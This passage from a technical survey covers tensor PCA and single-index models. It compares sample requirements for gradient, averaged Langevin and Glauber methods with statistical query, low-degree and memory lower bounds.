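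Regrouping the indices in pairs shows why this start helps. A tensor of order k in d dimensions becomes a tensor of order k/2 in d² dimensions, and the hidden unit vector becomes v₀v₀ᵀ, read as a list of d² numbers. Progress now depends on the alignment

α = v₀ᵀWv₀/‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Substituting d² for d and k/2 for k in the condition for power iteration gives a requirement of about

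d² / α^(k−4)

samples. At the identity, v₀ᵀWv₀ is 1 and ‖W‖ is √d, so α is 1/√d whatever v₀ is, and the requirement is d^(k/2). If W started at xxᵀ for a random unit vector x, α would be about 1/d and the requirement would be d^(k−2). For k = 6 and d = 1000, these are a billion and a trillion tensors. Plain gradient ascent on a vector needs about 10¹⁵.

Starting from the identity is closely related to averaging, because the mean of xxᵀ over the sphere is I/d. Setting W = I in the objective sums tensor entries over pairs of equal indices, so the first gradient is a sum of partial traces. For k = 4, the objective is a quadratic form in the d² entries of W, with the unfolded tensor as its matrix. Gradient ascent then acts like power iteration on the unfolded tensor, and even a random start needs only about d² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

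Ding and colleagues prove that, when k is even, the method recovers v₀ from about d^(k/2) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The noise need not be Gaussian, as long as its projections in all directions have similarly light tails. The algorithm reads each tensor once and stores about d² numbers.

For odd k ≥ 5, they first insert a fixed unit vector u into one slot. This leaves a tensor of even order k − 1 whose signal is weaker by a factor of ⟨u, v₀⟩. Since the sign of this factor is unknown, the algorithm runs twice, once with each sign. The number of samples is about

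d^((k−1)/2) / ⟨u, v₀⟩².

A random u has an overlap of about 1/√d, so the method needs d^((k+1)/2) samples. If u is the partial trace vector, the overlap is about d^(−1/4) and the method needs d^(k/2) samples. Ding and colleagues regard the method as local when u is random and global when u is the partial trace vector, because that vector contains information from the whole tensor.

### Langevin dynamics that never leaves the equator

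In *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, Wei, Damian and Lee returned to a single vector but changed the algorithm's output to the average of all the positions it visited. They ran Langevin dynamics on the sphere with so much noise that it hardly differed from a random walk.

If b(x) is the gradient of the objective along the sphere, the position changes according to

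dx = (ε·b(x) − ((d−1)/2)·x) dt + random motion along the sphere.

The small number ε sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise. The term with (d−1)/2 compensates for the curvature of the sphere and keeps x on its surface.

Now average this equation over a very long time. Since x stays on the sphere, its total displacement is bounded, and the average displacement per unit of time tends to zero. The random motion also averages to zero. The two remaining terms must therefore balance, which gives

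average of x = (2ε/(d−1)) × average of b(x).

The gradient is so weak that the positions are spread almost evenly over the sphere, so the average of b(x) along the path is close to its average over the whole sphere. When k is odd, this spherical average points in the direction of the partial trace. When k is even, Wei and colleagues instead average the matrix xxᵀ and take the leading eigenvector of the result.

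At any moment, the overlap between x and v₀ is only about 1/√d. The gradient shifts the distribution of positions so slightly that the shift is detectable only in an average over many positions. For k = 3 and d = 1000, the signal moves the average by roughly ε/d², or a millionth of ε. Reducing the random error below this level requires on the order of 10¹²/ε² independent positions.

For odd k, the theorem requires ε to be much smaller than d^(−(k−3)/2) and the running time to be at least of order d^k/ε². Under these conditions, the normalised average is a good estimate of v₀ with about d^((k+1)/2) samples. If only d^(k/2) samples are used, its overlap with v₀ is about d^(−1/4), and online stochastic gradient ascent can finish the search with another d^(k/2) samples. For even k, d^(k/2) samples are enough without a second stage.

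Wei and colleagues also simulated a related regression problem with d = 100, using SGD with one example per step and no added noise. In the runs for k = 3 and k = 5, the time-averaged vector converged to the hidden direction while the current vector stayed near the equator. For k = 4, the time-averaged vector did not find the direction, as the theory predicts, but the leading eigenvector of the averaged matrix did.

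Based on these runs, they conjecture that SGD can achieve the same rate for some range of step sizes, using its own sampling noise instead of the artificial noise. This is harder to prove because sampling noise depends on the data and is not equally strong in all directions. Even without a gradient, such noise would not spread the positions evenly over the sphere, so their average could be biased.

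### Two temperatures and one data set

Das and Schramm combined averaging with a change of temperature and proved in October 2026 that a Markov chain can go from a random start to an overlap close to 1 with about d^(k/2) samples. Part I covers hidden vectors whose entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d. It uses Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a coordinate at random and redraws its sign, with odds that favour the sign that gives the higher objective value. Part II covers arbitrary unit vectors and uses Langevin dynamics.

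For odd k, both algorithms have two phases:

1. Run the chain at a very high temperature and average its positions.
2. Round the average to a list of signs, or normalise it to length 1, and run the chain from there at a much lower, constant temperature.

The first phase approximates the averaged gradient, and the second climbs from that warm start to v₀. Both temperatures are needed because the signal's pull is too weak for the chain to climb at the high temperature, and a random start is too close to the equator at the lower one.

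A variation uses the same procedure for even and odd k. It appends a 1 to each position x and averages the outer product of (x, 1) with itself. The resulting matrix contains both the average of x and the average of xxᵀ. Its leading eigenvector gives the averaged gradient when k is odd and the leading eigenvector of the averaged second derivative when k is even. Das and Schramm also describe, but do not analyse, a version that would estimate this eigenvector during the run and store only the current position and one additional vector.

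Unlike Wei and colleagues' second stage, phase 2 uses no new samples. The main difficulty in the proof is therefore that the warm start depends on the same noise that the chain meets later. Once the overlap exceeds about

(d/n)^(1/(2(k−1))),

the dependence is harmless, because the signal in the gradient is then stronger than the noise even if all the noise points against v₀. For k = 3, the warm start itself exceeds this level when n is above d^(5/3), or 100,000 tensors for d = 1000. With 31,600 tensors, however, the warm start has an overlap of about 0.18 and the level is about 0.42. In between, the chain makes progress only if the noise is not unusually aligned against the signal.

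To rule out such an alignment, Das and Schramm split the noise landscape into its linear part and the rest. For odd k, the warm start depends on the noise only through the linear part, which is independent of the rest because all the noise is Gaussian. They then consider running phase 2 on pure noise, where the path contains no information about v₀, so only about 1/√d of the noise's push lies along v₀. A change-of-measure argument transfers this estimate to the real process, up to the moment when the overlap passes the safe level. They call this reverse planting, because proofs usually transfer estimates in the other direction, from data with a planted signal to pure noise.

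The guarantees hold once n is a large enough constant times d^(k/2), with no logarithmic factor. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (2025) confirms that spectral methods can succeed with a smaller n by running longer, though still in polynomial time. Das and Schramm leave open whether their Markov chains allow the same trade-off.

The proven running times are very long. For Glauber dynamics and odd k, the first phase takes about d^(3k) operations, compared with about d^k for spectral methods. For k = 3 and d = 1000, these are 10²⁷ and 10⁹ operations. The second phase adds only about d^k·log d. Das and Schramm believe that the long first phase is an artefact of their analysis, which requires an extremely high temperature and therefore averaging over a long time. They ask whether a better analysis could bring the running time close to that of spectral methods.

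### Asymmetric signals

When the signal is a product of k different vectors, the partial trace may contain almost no signal. Ding, Lin and Fang adapted the matrix method to this case for even k ≥ 4. They pair neighbouring vectors and use one matrix for each pair, so the first matrix estimates v₁v₂ᵀ, the second v₃v₄ᵀ, and so on. The algorithm updates one matrix at a time and processes each tensor once.

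Each matrix starts as a combination of the identity, scaled to norm 1/2, and a random rank-one matrix of the same norm. The identity contributes an alignment of about ⟨v₁, v₂⟩/(2√d), which is large if the two vectors are similar. The random part contributes about 1/d even if they are perpendicular. Because the right signs are unknown, the algorithm runs once for each of the 2^k sign combinations (16 for k = 4) and uses fresh samples to select the best result.

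If neighbouring vectors are nearly perpendicular, the initial alignment α is about 1/d. The requirement d²/α^(k−4) then gives d^(k−2) samples, which matches the theorem. The required number of samples falls as the vectors become more similar, and is d^(k/2) again for a symmetric signal.

The algorithm stores on the order of d² numbers and makes one pass over d^(k−2) samples. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches Dudeja and Hsu's lower bound of d^k on the product of memory, passes and samples. No single-pass algorithm with the same memory can therefore use substantially fewer samples. For k = 4, the algorithm uses d² samples, as do the best known polynomial-time algorithms. For k = 6, it needs d⁴ samples, while algorithms with more memory need d³.

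### What remains of the earlier conjectures

Ding and colleagues present their result as breaking the conjecture that gradient methods need at least d^(k−1) samples. It does break the broad form of the conjecture, which covers every method that follows stochastic gradients. The new results also contradict the common belief that local Markov chains are inherently worse at tensor PCA than methods that process the whole tensor at once.

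The conjecture by Ben Arous and colleagues is narrower. It concerns Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature from a uniformly random start, and none of the new algorithms contradicts it because each changes this setup. Ding and colleagues replace the single vector with a matrix. Wei and colleagues estimate from the average position instead of the last one at every order, and for even k and odd k ≥ 5 they also use a temperature that grows with d. Das and Schramm use both an average and a second temperature.

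Das and Schramm expect the narrower conjecture to be true. They believe that lowering the temperature without averaging would fail below d^(k−1). At high temperature, each position is almost uncorrelated with v₀, so without the average the second phase would begin from an essentially random start. Proving that this fails would establish the conjecture, but they consider such a proof out of reach of current methods.

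An algorithm with a long averaging phase or a matrix of parameters is arguably no longer plain gradient ascent. The wording of several of the papers supports this view. Biroli and colleagues describe their own averaging as global, and Das and Schramm call the averaged gradient a global statistic, although their chain approximates it through local moves. For tensor PCA, the long averages have no practical advantage, because anyone who has the tensor can compute the partial trace directly in about d^k operations.

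The objection to the name is fair, and we learn little from these results about what plain gradient ascent can do. But the algorithms show that gradients contain enough information to find v₀ from d^(k/2) samples, and running them doesn't require knowing that a partial trace exists. Das and Schramm's procedure can be run on any objective over the same space, and they conjecture that it also reaches the best known threshold for planted k-XOR. If it works on problems where nobody has worked out the right spectral method, the averaging will be useful for more than slowly computing a known quantity.

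### Comparison with the statistical query bound

For plain gradient methods on symmetric tensors, the statistical query bound of Dudeja and Hsu exceeds the actual number of samples only in the matrix case. With averaging or a matrix parameter, it does so at every order. The table ignores logarithmic factors.

| Order k | Statistical query estimation | Averaged gradient or second derivative alone | With a second stage | Bound divided by best gradient method |
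|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | d² | d² | d^(3/2) | √d |
| 4 | d³ | d² | d² | d |
| 5 | d³ | d³ | d^(5/2) | √d |
| 6 | d⁴ | d³ | d³ | d |

For k = 4 and d = 1000, the bound is a billion tensors, but the gradient methods need about a million. As in the matrix case, this is because the averaged second derivative is a noisy copy of v₀v₀ᵀ.

For odd k, the averaged gradient is a vector, and it is close to v₀ only if its noise is shorter than its signal. Getting close to v₀ in the first stage therefore takes d^((k+1)/2) samples, whether the errors are random or adversarial. With fewer samples, an adversary can cancel the signal completely. Random noise still leaves an overlap of at least about d^(−1/4) with v₀ when n is at least d^(k/2), and the second stage can amplify this overlap. This lowers the requirement by a factor of √d, but only for real samples, whose errors are random.

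The difference is larger for fully asymmetric signals. The statistical query bound is d^k tensors, while Ding, Lin and Fang's method needs d^(k−2), fewer by a factor of d². With k = 4 and d = 1000, the bound is a trillion tensors and the method needs a million.

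## Which lower bounds do fit gradient methods on real samples?

Two kinds of lower bound apply to gradient methods that compute gradients from sampled tensors. Low-degree bounds apply because a few gradient steps produce a polynomial in the data, and a memory bound applies because gradient methods store little between samples. Neither overstates how many samples gradient ascent needs in the matrix case. Researchers have also tried to repair the statistical query model, but they have not yet found a fix that works across problems.

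### The noise level changes the answer

An ordinary algorithm can replace 1000 tensors with noise variance 1 with one tensor with noise variance 1/1000 without loss. A statistical query algorithm can do better with the single cleaner tensor, because each query is a function of one sample and a less noisy sample allows more powerful queries.

In their paper on statistical queries, Dudeja and Hsu proved that averaging samples to make them less noisy is never worse, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose an oracle answers queries about averages of S tensors, and we want the mean of q(T₁), a function of a single tensor. We can instead query Q(T̄), the expected value of q(T₁) given the average T̄ of T₁, …, T_S. We can compute Q without knowing v₀ because T̄ is a sufficient statistic. Q has the same mean as q, and its variance is at most 1/S of q's variance. An oracle with n averaged samples can therefore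 replace one with about Sn original samples, up to a factor of order (log n)².

The reverse fails. If the noise variance is c/d for a small constant c, the algorithm can query

q(T) = max ⟨T, x^⊗k⟩ over all unit vectors x.

This is the maximum likelihood value for a single tensor. Its mean differs by at least 0.5 between signal and pure noise, and its variance is at most of order 1/d, so a constant number of queries with a constant effective sample size is enough to detect the signal. For k ≥ 3, no known polynomial-time algorithm computes this maximum at that noise level, but the model does not count the time spent inside a query.

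One tensor with noise variance c/d carries as much information as d/c tensors with variance 1. The statistical query threshold for testing at k = 3, measured in tensors with variance 1, therefore falls from about d² to about d as the variance falls from 1 to c/d. The best known polynomial-time methods need d^(3/2), so the threshold is too high at variance 1 and too low at variance c/d.

Dudeja and Hsu note that some variance between 1/d and 1 might give the expected threshold for every version of tensor PCA. They chose not to look for it, partly because a constant variance best matches the applications. For example, suppose we want to estimate μ from data points drawn from two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. If the distance between the clouds is comparable to their width, each point carries limited information, and we need about d points. With variance 1/d in tensor PCA, the signal-to-noise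 ratio of a single sample would instead grow with d.

They also object that adjusting the variance until the answer matches a widely believed threshold gives no way to predict the threshold of a new problem. This seems the more serious objection, since prediction is the main reason to study restricted classes of algorithms.

Brennan and colleagues propose weakening each sample until a constant number of samples is not enough to solve the problem, even with unlimited time, and increasing the number of samples to compensate. This rule does not depend on the expected answer. In planted clique, one can replace the single graph with n denser graphs that share the hidden clique. Keeping only the edges that appear in all n graphs produces a graph of the original kind. For tensor PCA, the rule excludes variances of order 1/d but allows any variance well above that, so it does not determine which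 noise level to use.

### A weaker criterion that predicts better

Many proofs of statistical query bounds use a quantity called the statistical dimension, which depends on how similar the data distributions of two random candidates are. If two candidate vectors have overlap ρ, their similarity in tensor PCA with noise variance 1 is

e^(ρ^k) − 1 ≈ ρ^k.

Brennan and colleagues define their version of the statistical dimension at n samples as the largest B such that the average absolute similarity is at most 1/n over every set of pairs that has probability at least 1/B². Any statistical query algorithm for testing then needs on the order of B queries to VSTAT(n/3).

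We can estimate this threshold from the overlap of two random vectors, which is typically 1/√d. If B = d^L, the most similar pairs we have to consider make up a fraction d^(−2L) of all pairs, and their overlap is only about √(4L log d / d). The condition therefore holds until n reaches d^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors. For k = 3, this matches the d^(3/2) bound that Brennan and colleagues proved. If the noise variance is σ², the similarity becomes about ρ^k/σ² and the threshold becomes σ²d^(k/2), which is equivalent to d^(k/2) tensors with variance 1. By this calculation, the prediction does not depend on the noise level as long as σ² is well above 1/d.

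At k = 3, the statistical dimension thus gives the same power of d as the best known polynomial-time methods, while the sharp bound for statistical query algorithms is d². The statistical dimension also agrees with the best known methods when the signal is fully asymmetric, because the similarity is then a product of k separate overlaps and is again about d^(−k/2). The sharp bound in that case is d^k. In both cases, the statistical dimension is the weaker proof technique but better predicts the number of samples these methods need.

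The difference at k = 3 comes from the absolute value in the definition. A query can separate many candidates from pure noise only if their similarities add up, but ρ³ is negative for half of all pairs. Suppose we give each candidate x a weight s(x), positive or negative, with mean square 1. However we choose the weights, the average of s(x)s(y)ρ³ over random pairs is at most

3/(d(d + 2)) ≈ 3/d².

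A single query can use only this much, which gives the d² threshold. The statistical dimension instead uses |ρ|³, which is typically about d^(−3/2). With d = 1000, the first quantity is 0.000003 and the second is 0.00003. For even k and a symmetric signal, ρ^k is never negative, and the two testing thresholds agree.

Brennan and colleagues proved that the statistical dimension is closely tied to low-degree polynomials. For Gaussian problems such as tensor PCA, if polynomials of degree about log B cannot detect the signal from n samples, then the statistical dimension is at least B at n samples, up to logarithmic factors. The converse roughly holds as well. The theorem requires that no function of very few samples can solve the problem. The usual form of planted clique violates this, because a single query can test whether the graph contains a clique of the given size.

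One consequence is that if a statistical query algorithm solves the testing problem with B queries to VSTAT(n), some polynomial of degree about log B solves it with slightly more than n samples. The converse fails for k = 3 and n between d^(3/2) and d², where a low-degree polynomial detects the signal but no statistical query algorithm with polynomially many queries does. A small statistical dimension only means that this method of proof gives no useful lower bound.

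### The same failure in other problems

Dudeja and Hsu point to two further problems where efficient, noise-tolerant methods need fewer samples than any statistical query algorithm with polynomially many queries.

In planted k-XOR, where the data are noisy products of k out of d hidden signs, algorithms with access to individual samples need about d^(k/2) samples, while statistical query algorithms need about d^k. Planted satisfiability has the same kind of gap. Each k-XOR sample involves k different positions, so a query has no repeated signs to cancel, and the number of samples needed is the same as for a fully asymmetric tensor. Only an algorithm with access to individual samples can cancel signs, by multiplying two samples that share some positions.

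The second problem is matrix mean estimation in operator norm, with its gap between log d and d samples. The hard examples in the proof are sparse matrices of zeros and ones whose mean has low rank. After rescaling, they give a bound of d² for estimating a low-rank mean, just as in the spiked Wigner model. The mismatch therefore does not depend on Gaussian noise. Wein attributes the mismatch in tensor PCA to the same operation, computing the spectral norm of a matrix, which takes more samples through the VSTAT oracle than with direct access to the data.

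### Stronger oracles and a geometric criterion

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala introduced a stronger oracle, MVSTAT, to account for the mismatch in planted satisfiability. Each query sorts the samples into several classes and specifies some groups of classes. The oracle returns an estimated frequency for every class. Within each specified group, the errors may add up to no more than VSTAT would permit for one question about the whole group, so an adversary cannot align many small errors in the directions that matter to the algorithm. With the right settings, MVSTAT supports a method for planted k-XOR that succeeds with about d^(k/2) samples.

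In 2021 Dudeja and Hsu asked for a similar oracle for tensor PCA, preferably one that works for many problems and has no strength parameter to adjust afterwards. They suggested looking for a milder adversary, under which the statistical dimension would determine exactly when statistical query algorithms succeed. Brennan and colleagues asked whether some other statistical query model could be shown to match low-degree polynomials by direct simulation. Wein reported in 2025 that MVSTAT and related oracles had not been widely used.

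In 2022, Bandeira and colleagues proposed a criterion for hardness based on a simplified version of the Franz–Parisi potential, which physicists use to predict when local algorithms such as Langevin dynamics get stuck. In tensor PCA with n samples, the similarity of two candidates with overlap ρ is about e^(nρ^k). The criterion leaves out the fraction 1/B² of pairs with the largest overlaps and classifies the problem as hard if the average of e^(nρ^k) over the remaining pairs stays bounded. For polynomial B, the average stays bounded until n reaches d^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors.

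Chen, Misiakiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds*, allowed the criterion to leave out any equally rare set of pairs, subject to a symmetry condition. They proved that for a broad class of problems the new criterion is essentially equivalent to statistical query hardness, as defined by the condition on the statistical dimension. The equivalence therefore does not extend to the sharp bound of d² at k = 3. For tensor PCA with a symmetric distribution of signals, the best pairs to leave out are again those with the largest overlaps, and the original criterion gives the same answer.

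Chen and colleagues have connected two existing ways of predicting hardness, but they have not fixed the problem with the oracle. The potential is meant to capture what local algorithms encounter, yet the criterion does not describe plain gradient methods on higher-order tensors, which need about d^(k−1) samples.

### Low-degree bounds cover only short runs

Low-degree bounds apply to real samples, with no adversary. Without the rescaling, each step of power iteration computes a polynomial in the entries of T̄. For k = 3, this polynomial has degree 1 after the first step, and each later step doubles the degree and adds 1, so the degree after K steps is 2^K − 1. That is 1023 after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

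Because the degree grows so fast, low-degree bounds rule out power iteration in the conjectured hard phase only for on the order of log d steps, as Dudeja and Hsu point out in their paper on communication complexity. Ruling it out for d^δ steps would require a bound for polynomials of degree exponential in d^δ. No such bound can hold throughout the hard phase, because higher-degree polynomials need fewer samples, and polynomials of much lower degree than this already succeed in part of the phase. A bound for long runs therefore has to use some property of the method other than its degree.

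### A bound on samples, passes and memory

Dudeja and Hsu used the fact that gradient methods store little information. In their model, an algorithm reads n real tensors one at a time, makes K passes over them, and keeps M bits of memory between tensors. It may update its memory with any function of the current memory and tensor, however long that function takes to compute.

For symmetric tensor PCA with noise variance 1, the product n·K·M must reach about

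d^⌈(k+1)/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the product is smaller by a fixed power of d, there are hidden vectors for which the estimate has an overlap of only about 1/√d, no better than a random guess.

The proof turns memory into communication. Imagine n machines that each hold one tensor and share a public blackboard:

1. The first machine runs the algorithm on its tensor and writes the resulting M bits on the board.
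2. The next machine reads them, continues the run on its own tensor, and writes down the new memory state.
3. The machines repeat this for K rounds, one for each pass over the data.

Each of the n machines writes KM bits, so the board holds nKM bits in total. An algorithm that uses few resources would therefore let the machines find v₀ with little communication.

The last step is to limit how much information the board can contain about v₀. Each bit is a yes-or-no function of one tensor, chosen based on what is already on the board, so it resembles a statistical query answered from a single real sample. When v₀ is a random sign vector, the squared variation of the function's mean with v₀ is at most about d^(−(k+2)/2) for even k and d^(−(k+1)/2) for odd k. In the range of the theorem, each bit adds at most about this much information, measured by the Hellinger distance between probability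 distributions. Estimating v₀ takes a constant amount of information, and dividing that by the amount per bit gives the bound on nKM.

Earlier general methods for proving communication bounds were too weak here because they also apply to an easier problem, in which the statistician knows all but one sign of v₀ and has to find the missing one. Only 2d candidates are left, so each machine can send the likelihood of every candidate using about d numbers. Combining these likelihoods solves the problem with as few samples as possible. These methods therefore cannot give a useful bound once each machine may send about d numbers, which is what a gradient method stores.

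The exponents match those for statistical query estimation of symmetric signals because both proofs limit how much a function of one tensor can reveal about the signal. With real samples, however, an algorithm can make up for this limit by using more memory or more passes over the data, as well as more samples.

In the matrix case, each step of power iteration takes one pass over the samples and stores the current vector and a running sum for the next one. These are 2d numbers, each needing at most a power of log d bits. With n a large enough multiple of d and about log d passes, the product n·K·M is d² up to logarithmic factors. This matches the theorem's lower bound, so the exponent is the smallest possible. Here the d² from the statistical query bound is the product of d samples and d numbers held in memory.

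### What the bound means for methods that store one vector

Suppose a method stores about d numbers and uses n = d^η samples and K = d^τ passes. For even k, the theorem requires

η + τ ≥ k/2.

This covers any method that computes its next vector by inserting some function of its current vector into the averaged tensor. It also covers gradient ascent with any step size, since adding a multiple of the current vector takes no extra memory. For k = 4 and d = 1000, ignoring constants and logarithms, such a method needs at least 32 passes with 31,600 tensors and at least 1000 passes with 1000 tensors.

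With a single pass, the number of samples must be at least about d^(k/2). For even k, online stochastic gradient ascent on one vector therefore cannot improve on the sample count of the best known polynomial-time methods by any power of d, whatever its step sizes. Unlike statistical query bounds, this is an unconditional theorem about real samples.

For even k, the exponent cannot be improved, because the partial trace method reaches it. Power iteration on the partial trace needs about d^(k/2) samples and log d passes. It stores d numbers, since it can compute each tensor's contribution as it reads the tensor. Plain gradient ascent needs about d^(k−1) samples, but it uses the same kind of memory and differs only in what it inserts into the tensor. The theorem bounds only resources, so it cannot explain this difference in sample counts.

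For odd k, the requirement is only η + τ ≥ (k−1)/2. At k = 3, this means n·K must be at least about d, which adds nothing because every method needs d samples anyway. Dudeja and Hsu believe their bound is too low by a factor of √d when k is odd.

The theorem also leaves much of the conjectured hard phase open. At k = 4 and n = d^(3/2), it does not rule out a method that stores one vector and makes √d passes, while the conjecture implies that no polynomial number of passes is enough. It also does not restrict the Langevin methods that average over very long runs, because they evaluate the gradient far more often than the bound requires. Still, it covers runs whose length grows like a power of d, which the low-degree bounds do not cover.

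For fully asymmetric signals, the product must reach d^k. When k is even, the unfolding method of Montanari and Richard attains this bound with about d^(k/2) samples and d^(k/2) stored numbers. It stores far more than the kd numbers in the unknown vectors, but the theorem shows that a method storing d^b numbers, with b < k/2, needs more than d^(k/2) samples or many more passes. Ding, Lin and Fang note that earlier algorithms for this problem stored at least d^(k/2) numbers.

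### What adversarial errors measure

Dudeja and Hsu still consider the statistical query bound useful as a measure of robustness, because it indicates how many samples an algorithm needs when the noise model may be somewhat wrong.

For example, suppose a measuring device adds 0.01 to every entry of every matrix in the spiked Wigner model. With d = 1000 and n = 10,000, this offset is as large as the sampling error in each averaged entry, so it would be hard to notice in any single entry. But the offsets form a rank-one matrix of norm 10, while the signal has norm 1. The leading eigenvector and gradient ascent would therefore both point in the direction of the offset instead of v₀. More samples would not help, because averaging does not remove the offset.

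A statistician who suspected a constant offset could subtract it, but an offset of −v₀v₀ᵀ would cancel the signal, and no algorithm could then find it. When the entries of v₀ are all ±1/√d, this offset stays within the sampling error until n reaches d². Once n exceeds d² by more than logarithmic factors, the matching statistical query algorithm works despite any pattern of offsets no larger than the sampling error.

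This is a demanding standard, and many departures from the model do much less harm. For instance, online gradient ascent does not need Gaussian noise. The statistical query bound is most relevant when the averages may contain systematic errors that line up with the signal. For independent noise with mean zero, the bound on samples, passes and memory is the better guide to what gradient methods need.

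## Do the same bounds misjudge the training of neural networks?

For neural networks, the query bound that papers usually quote is often lower than the number of samples plain training needs, the reverse of what happens in the spiked Wigner model. Modest changes to the training procedure can also reduce the number of samples needed to below this bound. Researchers have worked out both effects for single-index models, the learning problems closest to tensor PCA.

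### Labels that depend on one direction

In a single-index model, each sample is a pair (x, y). The input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries, and the label is

y = σ(⟨v₀, x⟩) + noise,

where v₀ is a hidden unit vector and σ is a function of one variable, the link function. The learner usually knows σ and has to find v₀. A single artificial neuron computes σ(⟨w, x⟩) for a trainable vector w, so the task amounts to training one neuron to imitate another.

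The difficulty depends on σ. We can write σ as a sum of normalised Hermite polynomials,

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, …,

with coefficients c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, plus a constant c₀. If w is a unit vector with overlap m, the mean of h_j(⟨w, x⟩)·h_k(⟨v₀, x⟩) is m^k when j = k and 0 otherwise. The average product of the neuron's output and the label is therefore

c₀² + c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …,

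and training tries to make it as large as possible. At a random start m is about 1/√d, so the first non-zero term after the constant dominates. The power of m in this term is the information exponent k*. The objective rises from the equator like m^(k*), so the saddle at zero overlap is as flat as in tensor PCA of order k*.

The function σ(z) = z³ has k* = 1, because the mean of z³·z is 3. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation, so z³ − 3z has k* = 3.

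Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) make the link to tensor PCA explicit in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*. If σ = h_k, the objective computed from n samples is ⟨T, w^⊗k⟩, where the tensor T has mean v₀^⊗k and its entries have errors of about 1/√n. They call the connection heuristic because the errors have a different structure. All d^k entries of one sample's tensor are functions of the same d numbers, so the errors are strongly correlated. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) note in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that the operator norm of the noise therefore grows like d^(k/2), compared with √d in tensor PCA.

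### Plain training and the correlational bound

Despite this difference, the sample sizes match those of tensor PCA. For k* ≥ 3, Ben Arous and colleagues showed that online SGD, which uses each sample for one step, needs about d^(k*−1) samples. For k* = 1 or 2, it needs about d samples, up to logarithmic factors.

Their proof that fewer samples are not enough keeps w on the sphere and assumes steps of size at most d^(−k*/2) when k* ≥ 2, which is a millionth for k* = 4 and d = 1000. Barzilai and Shamir proved the same lower bound for standard SGD, without restricting it to the sphere and with steps up to about 1/√d, or 0.03 for the same d. This theorem covers bounded target functions and two-layer networks whose width may grow like a power of d. Its proof analyzes the actual sampling noise and assumes no oracle.

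Each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input to a neuron's weights. If these multiples did not depend on the data, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with v₀ would stay near 1/√d. The multiples do depend on the data, but Barzilai and Shamir show that the weights still behave much this way as long as the average gradient is weak and rare samples do not dominate the updates. For deeper networks, they have to assume the condition on rare samples.

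Researchers often compare such results with a bound for correlational statistical queries (CSQ), which are limited to averages of y·h(x) for a chosen function h. Gradients of the squared error fit this form. For one sample, the gradient is a multiple of (f(x) − y)∇f(x), where f is the network. If the learner knows the distribution of x, it knows the mean of f(x)∇f(x) and needs only the average of y∇f(x), which is a correlational query.

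The CSQ bound is about d^(k*/2) samples, the same rate as for the best known polynomial-time methods in tensor PCA. For k* ≥ 3, online SGD needs many more samples than this.

### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues closed this gap by changing the loss. They replaced the loss at w with its average over the points w + λu, each rescaled to norm 1, where u is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. They then ran online SGD on this smoothed loss.

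Let S be the square of the gradient's average component along v₀, divided by the gradient's mean squared length. With the best step size, each sample raises the overlap m by about S/m. Without smoothing, S is about m^(2(k*−1))/d. For k* = 3 and d = 1000, S is about 10⁻⁹ at a typical starting point, so the overlap needs about a million samples to grow noticeably.

With smoothing and odd k*, S is about (λ²/d)^(k*−1)/d as long as m is below λ/√d. At λ = d^(1/4), or 5.6, it is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times larger. As in tensor PCA, averaging over many points cancels more of the noise than of the signal. The number of samples needed to leave the equator falls to about

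d^(k*−1) / λ^(2k*−4),

which equals d^(k*/2) at λ = d^(1/4), the largest value the theorem allows. Once w is close to v₀, the method turns the smoothing off.

Damian and colleagues tested this for k* = 3, 4 and 5 in dimensions from 256 to 8192. The number of samples needed to reach m² = 0.5 grew as a power of d, with fitted exponents close to k*/2. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* proves that averaged Langevin dynamics also reaches this rate on single-index models, without explicit smoothing.

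### Why this bound is too low for plain training

The CSQ bound is lower than the cost of plain training because of how researchers derive it. The proof compares the noise-free labels for two randomly chosen directions. Their correlation is the sum above, with m now the overlap of the two directions, so its leading term is about d^(−k*/2). As with the statistical dimension, the proof uses only such pairwise correlations. It shows that an algorithm with q queries needs a tolerance τ of at most about

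(log(qd)/d)^(k*/4).

Setting τ = 1/√n turns this into about d^(k*/2) samples. The calculation does not establish the full number of extra samples that adversarial errors require, whereas the sharp bound of Dudeja and Hsu does so for tensor PCA. It also ignores that SGD has access to the gradient only at its current point.

The statistical query bound in the 2024 paper by Damian and colleagues has the form d^(exponent/2) and, as they note, primarily measures detection. Dudeja and Hsu found that estimation in tensor PCA can take a further factor of d. Damian and colleagues leave open whether single-index models have a similar gap between detection and estimation, but they say it would be an artefact of the query model, because their algorithm finds v₀ from samples at the lower rate.

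Phase retrieval, with y = ⟨v₀, x⟩², suggests that the gap exists. For i ≠ j, the mean of y·x(i)·x(j) is 2v₀(i)v₀(j), which is ±2/d when every entry of v₀ is ±1/√d. An adversary can return zero for all of these queries until n reaches about d², whereas online SGD needs only about d samples. However, this argument rules out only one way of querying, and others might need fewer samples.

If the thresholds for symmetric tensors carried over in full, the sharp query bound would be d² samples for k* = 2 and 3, and d³ for k* = 4. That bound would exceed the number of samples online SGD needs at k* = 2, as in the spiked Wigner model, and equal it at k* = 3 and 4. This is only an analogy, but it shows that the reversal depends on which query bound one quotes as well as on the learning problem.

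### Transforming the labels

The CSQ bound is also too high for training procedures that use the labels differently. Take y = z³ − 3z without noise, where z = ⟨v₀, x⟩. The label has no correlation with z, but it exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2. If we replace each label by 1 when y > 2 and by 0 otherwise, the product of the new label and z has a mean of about 0.054. The information exponent therefore falls from 3 to 1, and about d samples are enough.

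The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any such transformation of the labels can achieve. Damian and colleagues give an equivalent definition in terms of the functions

ζ_k(y) = the mean of h_k(z) among samples with label y.

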